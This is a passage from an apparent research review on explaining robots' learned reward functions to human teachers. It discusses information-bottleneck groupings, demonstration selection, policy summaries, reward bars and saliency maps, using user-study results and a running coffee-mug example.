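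Workload rose with both full and nearly full reward information, so removing a few entries from a list seems to reduce it little. The removed entry may also be the one that is wrong, as the mug example shows. If a list is too long for the teacher, grouping its entries looks more promising than removing some of them.

Sanneman's thesis extends the comparison to team complexity and task complexity. Some of her experiments varied team complexity, the number of agents that share the work. Others varied task complexity, the number of tasks a person has to perform while receiving the explanation. Many teachers are in a similar situation. Someone steering a robot arm with one hand and watching a full mug has less attention to spare for a table of weights than a participant at a desk.

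Across all these experiments, Sanneman found that direct and complete information about the reward came with a higher workload, and that abstractions were a promising way to balance the two. She adds that the abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user. This fits the mug example, where one grouping of five weights hides the gap and another exposes it.

The result on team complexity is less expected, since participants gave better subjective ratings to scenarios with more agents. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. If so, a designer could make thirty features more manageable by dividing them among several robots. But the evidence for this consists of ratings, and people can rate an arrangement highly without understanding it better.

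### How the information bottleneck forms groups

People made the groupings in the 2022 experiments by hand. A robot whose reward changes after every lesson would need to produce new ones by itself, and for that it needs a definition of a good grouping. Sanneman and colleagues take theirs from the information bottleneck, a method from information theory for compressing something while keeping what is useful for a prediction. In their application, X stands for the inputs to the reward function, Y for the reward, and Z for the group to which an input belongs. The method looks for the groups that maximize

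I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Each I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much information one thing gives about another. I(Y;Z) is the *informativeness* of the grouping, or how much a person learns about the reward from the group alone. I(X;Z) is its *complexity*, or how much information the group gives about the exact input. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against a grouping, so a larger β produces fewer and coarser groups.

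Complexity has a simple form when every input is equally likely and belongs to exactly one group. If p(z) is the share of inputs in group z, then

I(X;Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A single group for everything has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal groups have 1 bit, and eight equal groups have 3 bits. Similarly, a language that distinguishes crimson from other reds has a more complex set of colour names than one with a single word for red, and its speakers can convey a shade more precisely.

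Informativeness has a weakness as a measure of quality, which is that it ignores how large a mistake is. Mistaking a weight of 0.3 for 0.2 and mistaking it for −5 can cost the same number of bits. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judge their groupings by *distortion* instead, the average squared error that remains when someone guesses the reward from the group:

D(Z;Y) = (1/n) Σ (ŷ(z) − y)²

Here n is the number of inputs, y is an input's true reward, and ŷ(z) is the best guess for the input's group, which is the group's average reward.

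The five weights of the busy table can serve as a worked example. The features are the inputs, and the robot's weights are the values to guess. The last column gives the laptop weight that a teacher would infer from each grouping.

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Apparent laptop weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five features together | 0 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| {upright, low} {vase, notebook, laptop} | 0.97 | 0.021 | 0.20 |
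| {upright, vase, notebook} {low, laptop} | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| {upright} {low, vase, notebook} {laptop} | 1.37 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Every feature separately | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |

The groupings in the second and third rows have the same complexity and the same informativeness, 0.97 bits, and differ only in distortion. The designer's grouping by kind removes hardly any of the error that a single average would leave, while grouping upright with vase and notebook removes almost two thirds of it. No other division into two groups has a lower distortion than this second grouping.

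Yet that grouping still hides the laptop's weight of zero. It combines the laptop with keeping the mug low, and their average weight is 0.1. A robot with a laptop weight of 0.1 would go round the laptop, so the teacher would wrongly expect route B. She sees the zero only when the explanation has three groups. Distortion is an average over all the features, so a grouping can score well on it and still be badly wrong about the one feature the teacher would have wanted to correct. Distortion measures how faithfully the groups describe the robot's reward, and it counts errors of the same size equally, whatever the teacher's goal.

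Complete lists can also be needlessly complex. The vase and the notebook have the same weight, so merging them reduces complexity from 2.32 to 1.92 bits without losing any information about the reward. With β at 0.5, the merged version scores 0.96 (1.92 − 0.96) in the formula above, compared with 0.76 (1.92 − 1.16) for the complete list. If a robot's reward had thirty features and twenty of them had a weight of zero, listing those twenty on one line headed "ignored" would also lose no information.

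Some evidence suggests that people find such compressed descriptions natural. Sanneman and colleagues cite research finding that many languages' words for colours, relatives and persons (such as "I" and "they") come close to the best possible balance between informativeness and complexity. People who make sketches likewise keep functionally useful details and sacrifice visual accuracy. However, vocabularies develop over generations, while a teacher first sees a robot's grouping when she has to use it.

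To generate the groupings, Sanneman and colleagues computed the reward for every possible input and passed the input-reward pairs to embo, an existing software package, which returns a series of solutions from coarsest to finest. No one has to name the groups or choose their number beforehand, and the procedure needs no information about the domain except its inputs and their rewards.

### Experiments with squares and colours

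Sanneman and colleagues then tested two hypotheses, that people's understanding would fall as distortion rose and that their workload would rise with complexity.

The first experiment used a five-by-five grid of squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. On the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with every horizontal or vertical step away from it. On the "random" grid, each square's reward was drawn at random, so the rewards of neighbouring squares were unrelated. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into regions and showed one value for each. They then ranked all 25 squares by importance, which gave a feature-ranking score, and marked the path they thought was best from one corner to the opposite corner, which gave a best-demonstration score. They also answered the six questions of the NASA Task Load Index. Each participant did this once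 for each grid.

In groupings built from the true reward, distortion falls whenever complexity rises, so an experiment that used only those couldn't separate the two effects. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also built groupings from two rewards unrelated to the task, one based on each square's column and the other on its row. The column groupings split the grid into vertical strips, and adding strips made them more complex but still a poor guide to the true reward. Each grid had 15 possible explanations, from three sources of groupings and five levels of complexity ranging from one region to eight.

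Fifty-one people took this survey. The researchers excluded six who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers, leaving 45, or about three people per explanation on each grid.

The second experiment replaced squares with 122 colours. Of the 47 people who completed it, the researchers excluded two. In one condition, a colour's reward was its blue value, from 0 to 1. In the other, the researchers divided the range of blue into eight bands and gave neighbouring bands very different rewards, so that a blue value of 0.124 had a reward of 0.5 and one of 0.126 had a reward of −0.5. To separate complexity from distortion, they also grouped colours by how red they were. This experiment also had 15 explanations. In the path task, participants crossed a grid and tried to collect the most valuable colour samples.

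The table gives Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, continuous reward | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
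| Colours, discontinuous reward | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Feature ranking supports the hypothesis in every condition. The workload correlations are all in the expected direction, but only the one for the random grid is significant on its own. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two conditions of each experiment and adjusted for some people reporting more workload than others on any task, complexity had a significant effect on workload in both the grid and colour experiments.

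A correlation of −0.97 is remarkable for a survey of 45 people, but the test's design may account for much of it. The heat map was still in view when participants ranked the squares, so they could read most of the order off it. The more distorted the map, the further that order was from the correct one. The result is useful because it establishes that people can read such a map correctly, but doing so is easier than building up a picture of the reward and remembering it. A teacher with a screen beside her could also keep the explanation in view, but one who puts it away before picking up the mug would have to rely on memory.

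The scores are hard to interpret. According to the fitted line for the grids, a person who saw an explanation with no distortion would score only 0.35 on feature ranking, although a perfect answer should score 1. I estimate from the formula that a random order of 25 different squares would average about a third.

Sanneman and colleagues do not explain why the level is so low. Careless answers are an unlikely cause, since they would not follow distortion so closely. The trend is therefore more reliable evidence than the level. On the path task, the same kind of line predicts a nearly perfect score with no distortion and about 0.58 with a distortion of 0.2.

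The path results for colours were not significant in either condition, or when the researchers combined the two. Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck, even with a grouping that carried no useful information. The heat map for the colours was also separate from the planning grid, so participants had to look up each sample's colour, find its value and apply it to the grid. On the square grids, the values were shown directly on the squares they had to cross. A teacher who tries to predict a route from a list of weights has to do a similar translation, and probably a longer one.

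That extra step shows in the workload too. In the fitted lines, workload starts at about 80 points for a grid explanation with a single region and rises by 33.5 points for each bit of complexity. For colours it starts at 156, and the 76-point difference is about the same as the increase on the grids from one region to five equal ones. The comparison is rough because different people took the two surveys and the tasks differed in other ways, but it suggests that where an explanation appears can matter as much as its level of detail.

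Grouping may also work better for continuous rewards than for discontinuous ones. In both experiments, the link between distortion and feature ranking was stronger for the continuous reward. This is mildly encouraging for the mug robot, because distance from a laptop varies smoothly and the area around the laptop makes a natural region. It would be less encouraging for a robot whose rules have many exceptions, such as one that is allowed to cross all but two of the rugs in a house.

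Sanneman and colleagues suggest that designers use these results by setting the highest workload a user should bear, working out how much complexity this permits, and then minimizing distortion at that level. With the fitted line for the grids and a ceiling of 150 points, the permitted complexity is (150 − 79.8) / 33.5, or about 2.1 bits, which is roughly four equal regions. The ceiling would have to differ between people, and somebody has to choose it. Sanneman and colleagues worry that engineers might choose explanations that satisfy their own requirements but that users struggle with.

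The straight-line relationship may not hold for the coarsest explanations, either. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation could become so simple that it is harder to interpret, which would raise workload again. For example, if a mug robot displayed only the average weight of all its features, 0.26, its teacher would have to guess the individual weights. The participants in these experiments also did not go on to teach the agent, so the results concern only what people could learn from an explanation and how tiring they found it.

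### Rewards that nobody can list

One objection to this evidence is that the reward functions were very small and a person could see everything they depended on. A participant could point to any of the 25 squares or 122 colours. A robot that learns its reward from camera images with a neural network may have millions of weights, none of which stands for a feature such as distance from a laptop. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe such black-box representations as an obstacle to verifying what an agent has learned and to preventing harmful behaviour. Printing all of the network's weights would be possible but useless, and printing only some of them would be no better.

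The objection is stronger against lists than against groupings, because the information bottleneck needs only inputs and their rewards, not readable features. A neural network can supply a reward for any input. Sanneman and colleagues see simplified explanations of the reward functions used to train language models as a promising direction. One hurdle is that the exact method they used slows down as the number of inputs grows, though they point to approximate versions that can handle larger problems.

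Describing the groups to a person is likely to be harder than computing them. A heat map can show anybody where four regions of a grid are, but there is no such map for four groups of camera images. The images in a group have similar rewards, but they may have nothing else in common that a person could name. A dark kitchen and a tilted mug might end up together only because the network scores them alike. The teacher would then have an accurate grouping and no way to connect it with laptops. If designers instead translate the network's reward into features that she knows, she can read the result, but its accuracy depends on the translation, and it will leave out any behaviour that the chosen features don't capture.

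Some researchers conclude that people should avoid approximate explanations like these, which are made after the fact for systems that weren't designed to be readable. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that debate but favor such explanations because many black-box systems currently come with none. Approximation poses a particular risk for a teacher because she can't tell an error in the explanation from a gap in the learned reward. She may correct something the robot has already learned, or overlook something it hasn't.

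Sanneman and Shah expected displays of behaviour to work better than statements about features in some conditions, including when people can't read the features. The later experiments varied the number of features, simultaneous tasks and agents. Direct information therefore succeeds with longer lists of features that people can read, but the prediction about features they can't read remains open.

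## Showing the teacher how the agent behaves

A teacher can watch a robot act, for example by carrying a mug across the table, even if nobody can interpret its features. She then has to infer a reward from the robot's behaviour, as the robot did from her demonstrations. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) argue in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that people do this naturally and don't need to be able to write down the weights. To predict what a robot will do, they only need a rough sense of the trade-offs it will make.

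The inference works by comparison. If the robot takes trajectory ξ* when it could have taken ξ′, its weights must satisfy

w·φ(ξ*) ≥ w·φ(ξ′)

Suppose the laptop is in the middle of the table and the robot takes route A, past the laptop, instead of route B. Both routes keep the mug equally upright. Route A scores 0.3 more for staying low and 0.8 less for distance from the laptop, so the laptop's weight can be at most three eighths of the weight for staying low. The teacher wants it to be one and a half times the weight for staying low. She can tell from the run that the robot's weights differ from the ones she wants, but not which weight is wrong.

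When the laptop is at the far edge of the table, its reward weight doesn't affect the comparison, just as it didn't during the lessons, so a rollout there looks perfect whatever the robot has learned about laptops. Similarly, a self-driving car on an empty highway keeps to its lane and the speed limit however it trades safety against speed. Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 highway scenes for a simulated car, and in most of them it could reach its goal without reacting to the other car.

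### Choosing examples with a model of the viewer

To find the scenes worth showing, Huang and colleagues model what a viewer would conclude from each one. The viewer starts with many possible sets of weights, all equally likely, and updates their probabilities after each example:

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · P(ξ₂ | w) · …

The algorithm works out how the car would drive in each scene and picks the scene that most raises the probability of the car's true weights. It repeats this with the updated probabilities and stops after ten examples or when another one wouldn't help.

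The difficult part is P(ξ | w), which is how plausible the viewer would find a trajectory if the car had weights w. An exact viewer rejects any weights for which the trajectory isn't the best one. A single example was enough to teach such a viewer, because every wrong set of weights produced a path that was at least slightly different in the chosen scene. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modelled approximate viewers, who either keep any weights whose best trajectory is close to the one they saw, or treat weights as less likely the further their best trajectory is from it. "Close" could mean a similar reward, a similar path on the road, or the same strategy, such as merging behind another car.

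Of the 191 people who took part online, 161 passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples chosen for one model of the viewer, then looked at six new scenes and picked which of four trajectories matched the car's driving style. Each answer was scored as the participant's confidence from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong. The best model assumed that people reject reward weights whose path would look clearly different on the road from the one shown. People who saw its examples scored significantly higher than those who saw the single example chosen for a viewer who makes exact inferences (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than that single example, and the number of examples barely correlated with the score (0.03).

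Huang and colleagues then recruited 33 more people to watch eight random scenes, as a passenger might see when riding along. The best model's advantage over random scenes wasn't significant (p = 0.23). The model's weakness was that viewers generalized too far from one strategy. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. On tests where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither kind of merge.

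The researchers therefore made the algorithm cover both strategies in each kind of scene and tested this with another 63 people. The best model with coverage beat random scenes (p = 0.049), while random scenes with coverage were not significantly better than random scenes without it (p = 0.159). I find this encouraging but weak evidence, because the first result is barely significant and Huang and colleagues didn't correct it for multiple comparisons.

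The same mistake could reassure the mug robot's teacher too soon. Suppose the robot has learned a laptop weight of 0.1. On the usual table it takes route B, which goes round the laptop, so she concludes that it has learned about laptops. On another table, going round means lifting the mug so high that route B scores only 0.3 for staying low. There the robot goes past the laptop, because its learned reward is 0.71 for going past and 0.65 for going round. She would want it to go round, which scores 0.83 by her own preferences, against 0.73 for going past. She needs to see both runs to know that the laptop weight is above zero but still too low.

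### Lessons that go from easy to hard

Machine teaching means choosing examples so that a learner reaches a particular conclusion. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to people who watch a robot. They measure a demonstration by its *behaviour equivalence class*, the set of reward weights under which it would still be the best thing to do. The smaller this set, the more an ideal viewer learns. In one demonstration, a delivery robot spends ten actions on a delivery, including two to get around some mud. An ideal viewer can infer that the delivery is worth at least ten actions and that entering the mud is at least as bad as taking two extra actions.

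Their algorithm builds a lesson in four steps:

1. It turns every possible demonstration into limits on the weights and removes the redundant limits. It then keeps adding the demonstration that covers the most remaining limits until it has covered them all.
2. It fills the rest of the lesson with less informative demonstrations, which should be easier to follow.
3. Among similarly informative candidates, it prefers scenes that resemble their neighbours in the lesson and contain little clutter. A new patch of mud then stands out as the reason for a detour.
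4. It puts the demonstrations in order from easiest to hardest.

The first step comes from an earlier algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, which looks for the shortest lesson for an ideal viewer. Lee and colleagues tested such lessons on 54 people, who watched two or three demonstrations in each of three simple grid games and then gave the best path in six new layouts per game. People answered 61% correctly after the lessons that should have taught the most, compared with 65% and 67% after lessons that should have taught less. The difference wasn't significant, but people rated the demonstrations that should have been most informative as the least informative.

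In a second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Easy-to-hard lessons worked about as well as the same lessons in reverse. The visual choices in the third step mattered more than the order. On the hardest tests, people who saw similar, uncluttered scenes got 45% right, while those who saw dissimilar, cluttered ones got 31%. No group in either study averaged more than 50% on those tests, so people largely missed the finer trade-offs.

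One reason may be that some people weren't inferring a reward. One participant described memorizing the pattern of each level and matching the best moves to it. Two coders each sorted the same 47 comments about how people had approached the task. They classed 25 and 27 as reasoning about rewards, 7 and 9 as imitation, and the rest as unclear. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) had already proposed that people might imitate, and tested summaries designed for each way of learning. Someone who imitates the mug robot can predict its route on a similar table, but has little basis for predicting it when the laptop moves.

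### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

Lee and colleagues also suspected that they had compared each demonstration with the wrong alternatives. The standard calculation changes one of the robot's actions and then lets it continue as well as possible, but a person is more likely to compare the robot's path with the one she expected. If she has seen the delivery robot take two extra actions to avoid mud, she knows that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is. She might then expect the robot to take four extra actions to avoid mud in the next scene. The robot drives through instead, because its penalty for mud is only as large as the penalty for three actions. From this unexpected choice, she learns that the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four actions.

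In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) built this comparison into their algorithm. It samples weights the viewer might currently believe and computes the path she would expect under each. It then shows the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining possibilities, updates its model of her beliefs, and repeats until no demonstration would rule out any more.

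Either this method or Huang and colleagues' could justify putting the mug robot's laptop in the middle of the table, where a teacher who believes the laptop's weight is 0.3 expects route B but sees route A. With the laptop at the edge, she sees what she expected. However, both methods require the robot to have a feature for distance from the laptop, and someone must be able to stage or simulate the scene.

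In the 2022 study, the researchers analysed results from 212 of the 216 participants, excluding four outliers. Participants learned which features mattered in each of three games, watched five or seven demonstrations per game to infer their weights, and then predicted the robot's path in new layouts. Half saw demonstrations chosen against their likely expectations, and the other half saw demonstrations chosen by the 2021 method. Within each half, some lessons introduced the features gradually, starting with two at a time. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

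| Choice of demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | Together | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 2021 method | Gradually | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Against expectations | Together | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Against expectations | Gradually | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Lee and colleagues report that demonstrations chosen against expectations lowered performance on easy tests from 0.90 to 0.83 and raised it on hard ones from 0.37 to 0.44, with no significant difference overall. This trade-off seems avoidable, because in their table the whole loss on easy tests comes from the group that saw all the features at once. The group that saw them gradually did as well as any other group on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones, though that lead wasn't statistically significant. It also reported the most mental effort.

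*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) alternates demonstrations with tests so that, unlike a fixed lesson, the teaching can adapt to the viewer. It represents the viewer's beliefs as a large set of weighted guesses about the reward, updates them from her answers, and chooses the next demonstrations to address what she has misunderstood.

Rithika Narayan's 2025 thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, adds two classroom techniques to this approach. One group of participants explained their predictions in writing. Another saw the robot take a wrong path, based on common mistakes in an earlier study, and had to correct the path and explain the error. A control group only made predictions. Thirty-nine people took the first test, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

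The abstract suggests that these techniques help people remember the robot's policy. The averages favor the techniques, but the changes between the tests did not differ significantly across groups, either in number of correct answers (p = 0.590) or in regret (p = 0.234). With only 8 to 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, so it doesn't show whether the techniques work. Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about features and their costs, and they generally outperformed those who reasoned in other ways. Only two mostly imitated, which is too few for a fair comparison.

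Participants in all these studies were learning about a robot whose reward was correct by definition, and they did not teach it afterward. Merker and colleagues, however, compared a rollout with a stated explanation on a real robot arm, and they collected demonstrations after the rollout.

### Policy summaries

The methods so far need a model of how the viewer learns. A policy summary can do without one by showing a few short clips of the agent in states that matter. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select those states from the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

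I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In the experiments, the algorithm ran an agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five most important states it found. It showed each one in a clip of the 40 consecutive states around it, and left a gap between the chosen states so that the clips wouldn't overlap. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This stops five nearly identical moments from filling the summary.

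Amir and Amir tested the summaries with agents trained on 200, 400 or 2,000 games of a version of Pac-Man. Forty people watched pairs of summaries and chose which agent should play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

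People who saw only the start of a game often misjudged the best agent, apparently because it took risks early. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. For the pair of agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

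HIGHLIGHTS can also miss scenes a teacher needs to see, because it measures importance with the agent's own values. If we treat the mug robot's choice among routes A, B and C as a single decision, its values are 0.70, 0.64 and 0.20, so the importance is 0.50. Moving the laptop to the edge of the table doesn't change this, since the robot gives the laptop no weight. HIGHLIGHTS is therefore no more likely to show that scene, even though it would reveal to the teacher that the robot ignores the laptop.

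Even using the teacher's values would help only a little. With them, the importance is 0.56 with the laptop in the middle and 0.50 with it at the edge. The difference is small because the formula compares the best route with route C, which tips the mug and which the robot would never choose. Amir and Amir acknowledge both that a poor agent may not recognize important states and that a terrible action can dominate the measure. A teacher would get more from the scenes where the robot's choice loses her the most value, such as the one where it takes route A and she loses 0.18, but finding them requires the reward that the robot has failed to learn.

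Summaries also make it difficult to compare agents. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents of very different ability can have similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they act alike in the most important states. By the same reasoning, a teacher who watched one summary before a lesson and another afterwards could miss an improvement. The paper proposes showing states where the agents disagree, which would help this teacher more.

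Researchers still build on HIGHLIGHTS, the 2018 method. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines its clips with a breakdown of the rewards behind each action, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes related summaries that list critical states or the landmarks an agent tries to reach.

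### When nobody can read the features

Sanneman and Shah predict that displays of behaviour suit rewards with unreadable features. The studies of inference don't test this prediction, because their models assume that the viewer already knows the features. Lee and colleagues told participants what the features were, so participants had to work out only the weights. Huang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how a robot and a person could agree on which features matter.

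A viewer who doesn't have the right features in mind may infer the wrong reward from an accurate demonstration. Suppose a robot that carries coffee has a neural network that has learned to avoid bright objects. The robot goes around an open laptop with a lit screen, so its teacher concludes that it keeps coffee away from laptops, but it would still carry a mug right over a closed one. A demonstration with the laptop closed could correct her, but nothing would lead an algorithm to choose it if the algorithm models her as thinking about distance from the laptop.

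The Pac-Man experiments partly answer this. Participants could pick the better agent without knowing the seven features it used to calculate its Q-values, because they knew the rules of the game and could judge whether it was playing well. A teacher likewise knows what she wants, so she can see that a mug over a laptop is a mistake even if she can't tell what the robot was responding to. For unreadable rewards, then, the claim is more plausible about noticing mistakes than about inferring the reward.

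But the teacher has to see the robot make the mistake. HIGHLIGHTS can choose clips without readable features, since a neural network can supply the Q-values it uses. But the gap doesn't show up in those values, so HIGHLIGHTS may pass over the scene that would reveal it. The methods that would look for that scene need features that the robot and the teacher share. So when nobody can read the features, the teacher may have to choose the test scenes herself, and she is unlikely to think of closing the laptop.

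## Reward bars, saliency maps and feature attributions

A run can show the teacher a mistake without showing the reason for it. Researchers have tried to supply the reason alongside the behaviour, either by splitting the agent's expected reward into parts or by highlighting the inputs that most affect that reward.

### Splitting the reward into bars

Reward decomposition needs a reward function that is a sum of meaningful components, such as one for each feature of the mug task. An ordinary agent learns a single Q-value for each action. With decomposition it learns a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each component c, and it updates that value after every step:

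Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′))

R_c is the reward of type c the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The agent adds up the component values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The display shows those values as bars, so the teacher sees the numbers the agent used to choose.

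Suppose the mug robot treats each route as a single action. The second robot in the table, which has the inflated weight of 0.9 for staying low, also takes route A.

| Robot and route | Upright | Low over the table | Distance from the laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug robot, route A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Mug robot, route B | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Second robot, route A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.43 |
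| Second robot, route B | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 1.40 |

The two runs look identical, but their reward bars differ. The mug robot has no laptop bar on either route. The second robot's laptop bar favours route B by 0.24, but its bar for staying low favours route A by slightly more, 0.27.

Bars can reveal the gap even in the original lessons, where a rollout looks perfect. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table and the distance score is 1 on every route, a correctly taught robot would show a laptop bar of 0.3 each time, while the mug robot would show none. Bars also depend less on units than a list of weights does. Each bar here is a weight multiplied by a feature's value, so switching from metres to centimetres leaves it unchanged.

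However, a bar combines how much the agent values something with how much of it the agent expects to get. In the Pac-Man experiment from *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. A teacher who read the tall bar for normal pills as a high weight would be wrong.

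Designers also have to choose the components before training. A reward that a neural network has learned as a whole has no separate components, and components that suit an engineer may mean little to a teacher. The same paper suggests asking users which components they would recognize.

### Highlighting the inputs

Feature attribution scores each input by its effect on the output, and it doesn't need components. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear reward, each feature's gradient is its weight, so the mug robot's attributions repeat its full list of weights in every scene. For a neural network, the gradient can differ between scenes, so each explanation holds only near the scene it was computed for.

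LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) samples many states close to the one being explained, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

A saliency map turns such scores into a picture, with brighter colours where an input has more effect. Some maps use gradients. Others come from perturbation, in which a program blurs part of an image or alters an object and records how much the output changes. Many maps show only the size of an effect:

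saliency of feature i = |∂R/∂φᵢ|

Taking the absolute value removes the sign. A mug robot with a laptop weight of −0.3 would steer towards laptops, but its map would be the same as a correctly taught robot's. This error is realistic because the original lessons fit a negative laptop weight as well as they fit zero.

### Bars and maps in a strategy game

An experiment at Oregon State University compared reward bars, saliency maps, both together and no explanation. It first appeared in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyses it at greater length. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, watched an agent play a simple game in which it chose one of four quadrants for its tank to attack. The bars covered six reward types, one each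 for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

To make the maps, the researchers altered one object at a time. They removed a tank, turned an enemy into a friend, swapped a large object for a small one or a city for a fort, or changed an object's health by 30%. The bigger the resulting change in a component's value, in either direction, the brighter the object on the map.

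At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies, not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Finer points earned a little extra credit. A participant could therefore get full marks without knowing how much the agent valued anything.

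Only the group with both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars outscored those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). But the higher-scoring side of each pooled comparison includes the group that saw both, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a single format.

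However, people who saw bars reported significantly more mental demand on the NASA Task Load Index than people who saw only maps. People who saw both felt more time pressure than the sum of the separate effects of bars and maps would predict.

Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. Each of the four groups, including the one without explanations, was the most accurate at several decision points, and no group improved during the session. At three points the combined group did worst and the group without explanations did best. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health, while someone in the combined group considered the agent's own health, then friend or enemy status, then enemy health, and got it wrong. The combined group could see four rows of maps while the maps-only group saw one, so the experiment can't separate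 the effect of combining two formats from the effect of showing more information.

More interesting for a teacher is that the agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, probably because none of the six reward types concerned tanks. At the three decision points with an enemy tank, the two groups that saw reward bars predicted the agent's actions best. This is some evidence that people can notice a missing reward type, at least in a set of six.

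The agent also expected heavy losses from damage to its own side, even for actions that attacked enemies. Its behaviour gave no sign of this, because it never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. Eight participants noticed the expected losses, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars therefore had an advantage over watching alone, but most of the around 60 people who saw them missed these losses.

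A teacher who did notice might still wrongly blame the reward function. During training the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its estimates of future reward still included those accidents after the random actions stopped. Because the bars show these estimates, an error in them looks just like an error in the reward function, but a new demonstration of the goal wouldn't fix it.

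Anderson and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could only have hindered that majority.

### Why maps have done worse than bars

Anderson's participants preferred to reason using the reward bars. When people in the combined group predicted a move by imagining how the agent would explain it, 91% of those imagined explanations involved only the bars.

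*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested reward bars without saliency maps. In a driving game with 127 participants and in Pac-Man with 159, people judged which of two reward components an agent prioritized, or whether it treated them equally. They saw either short videos or still images with bars, showing either typical moments or important ones chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Bars improved accuracy in both games.

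The choice of scene mattered mainly when the agent's preferences were similar in strength. For one driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people answered correctly 55% of the time with bars on important moments and 44% with bars on typical ones. With videos alone, they were right 26% and 18% of the time, below the one-third expected from guessing. The bars didn't make people more confident or satisfied than the videos did, so a designer who relied on ratings would have missed the benefit. The researchers concede that their task suited bars especially well, because it asked about the quantities the bars display.

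Saliency maps are harder to interpret, because a bright laptop on a map means that the laptop affects the output, but the teacher still has to work out how. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes a Pac-Man experiment in which people could match maps of important objects to the right game scenes, but the maps helped them predict what the agent would do no more than plain screenshots did.

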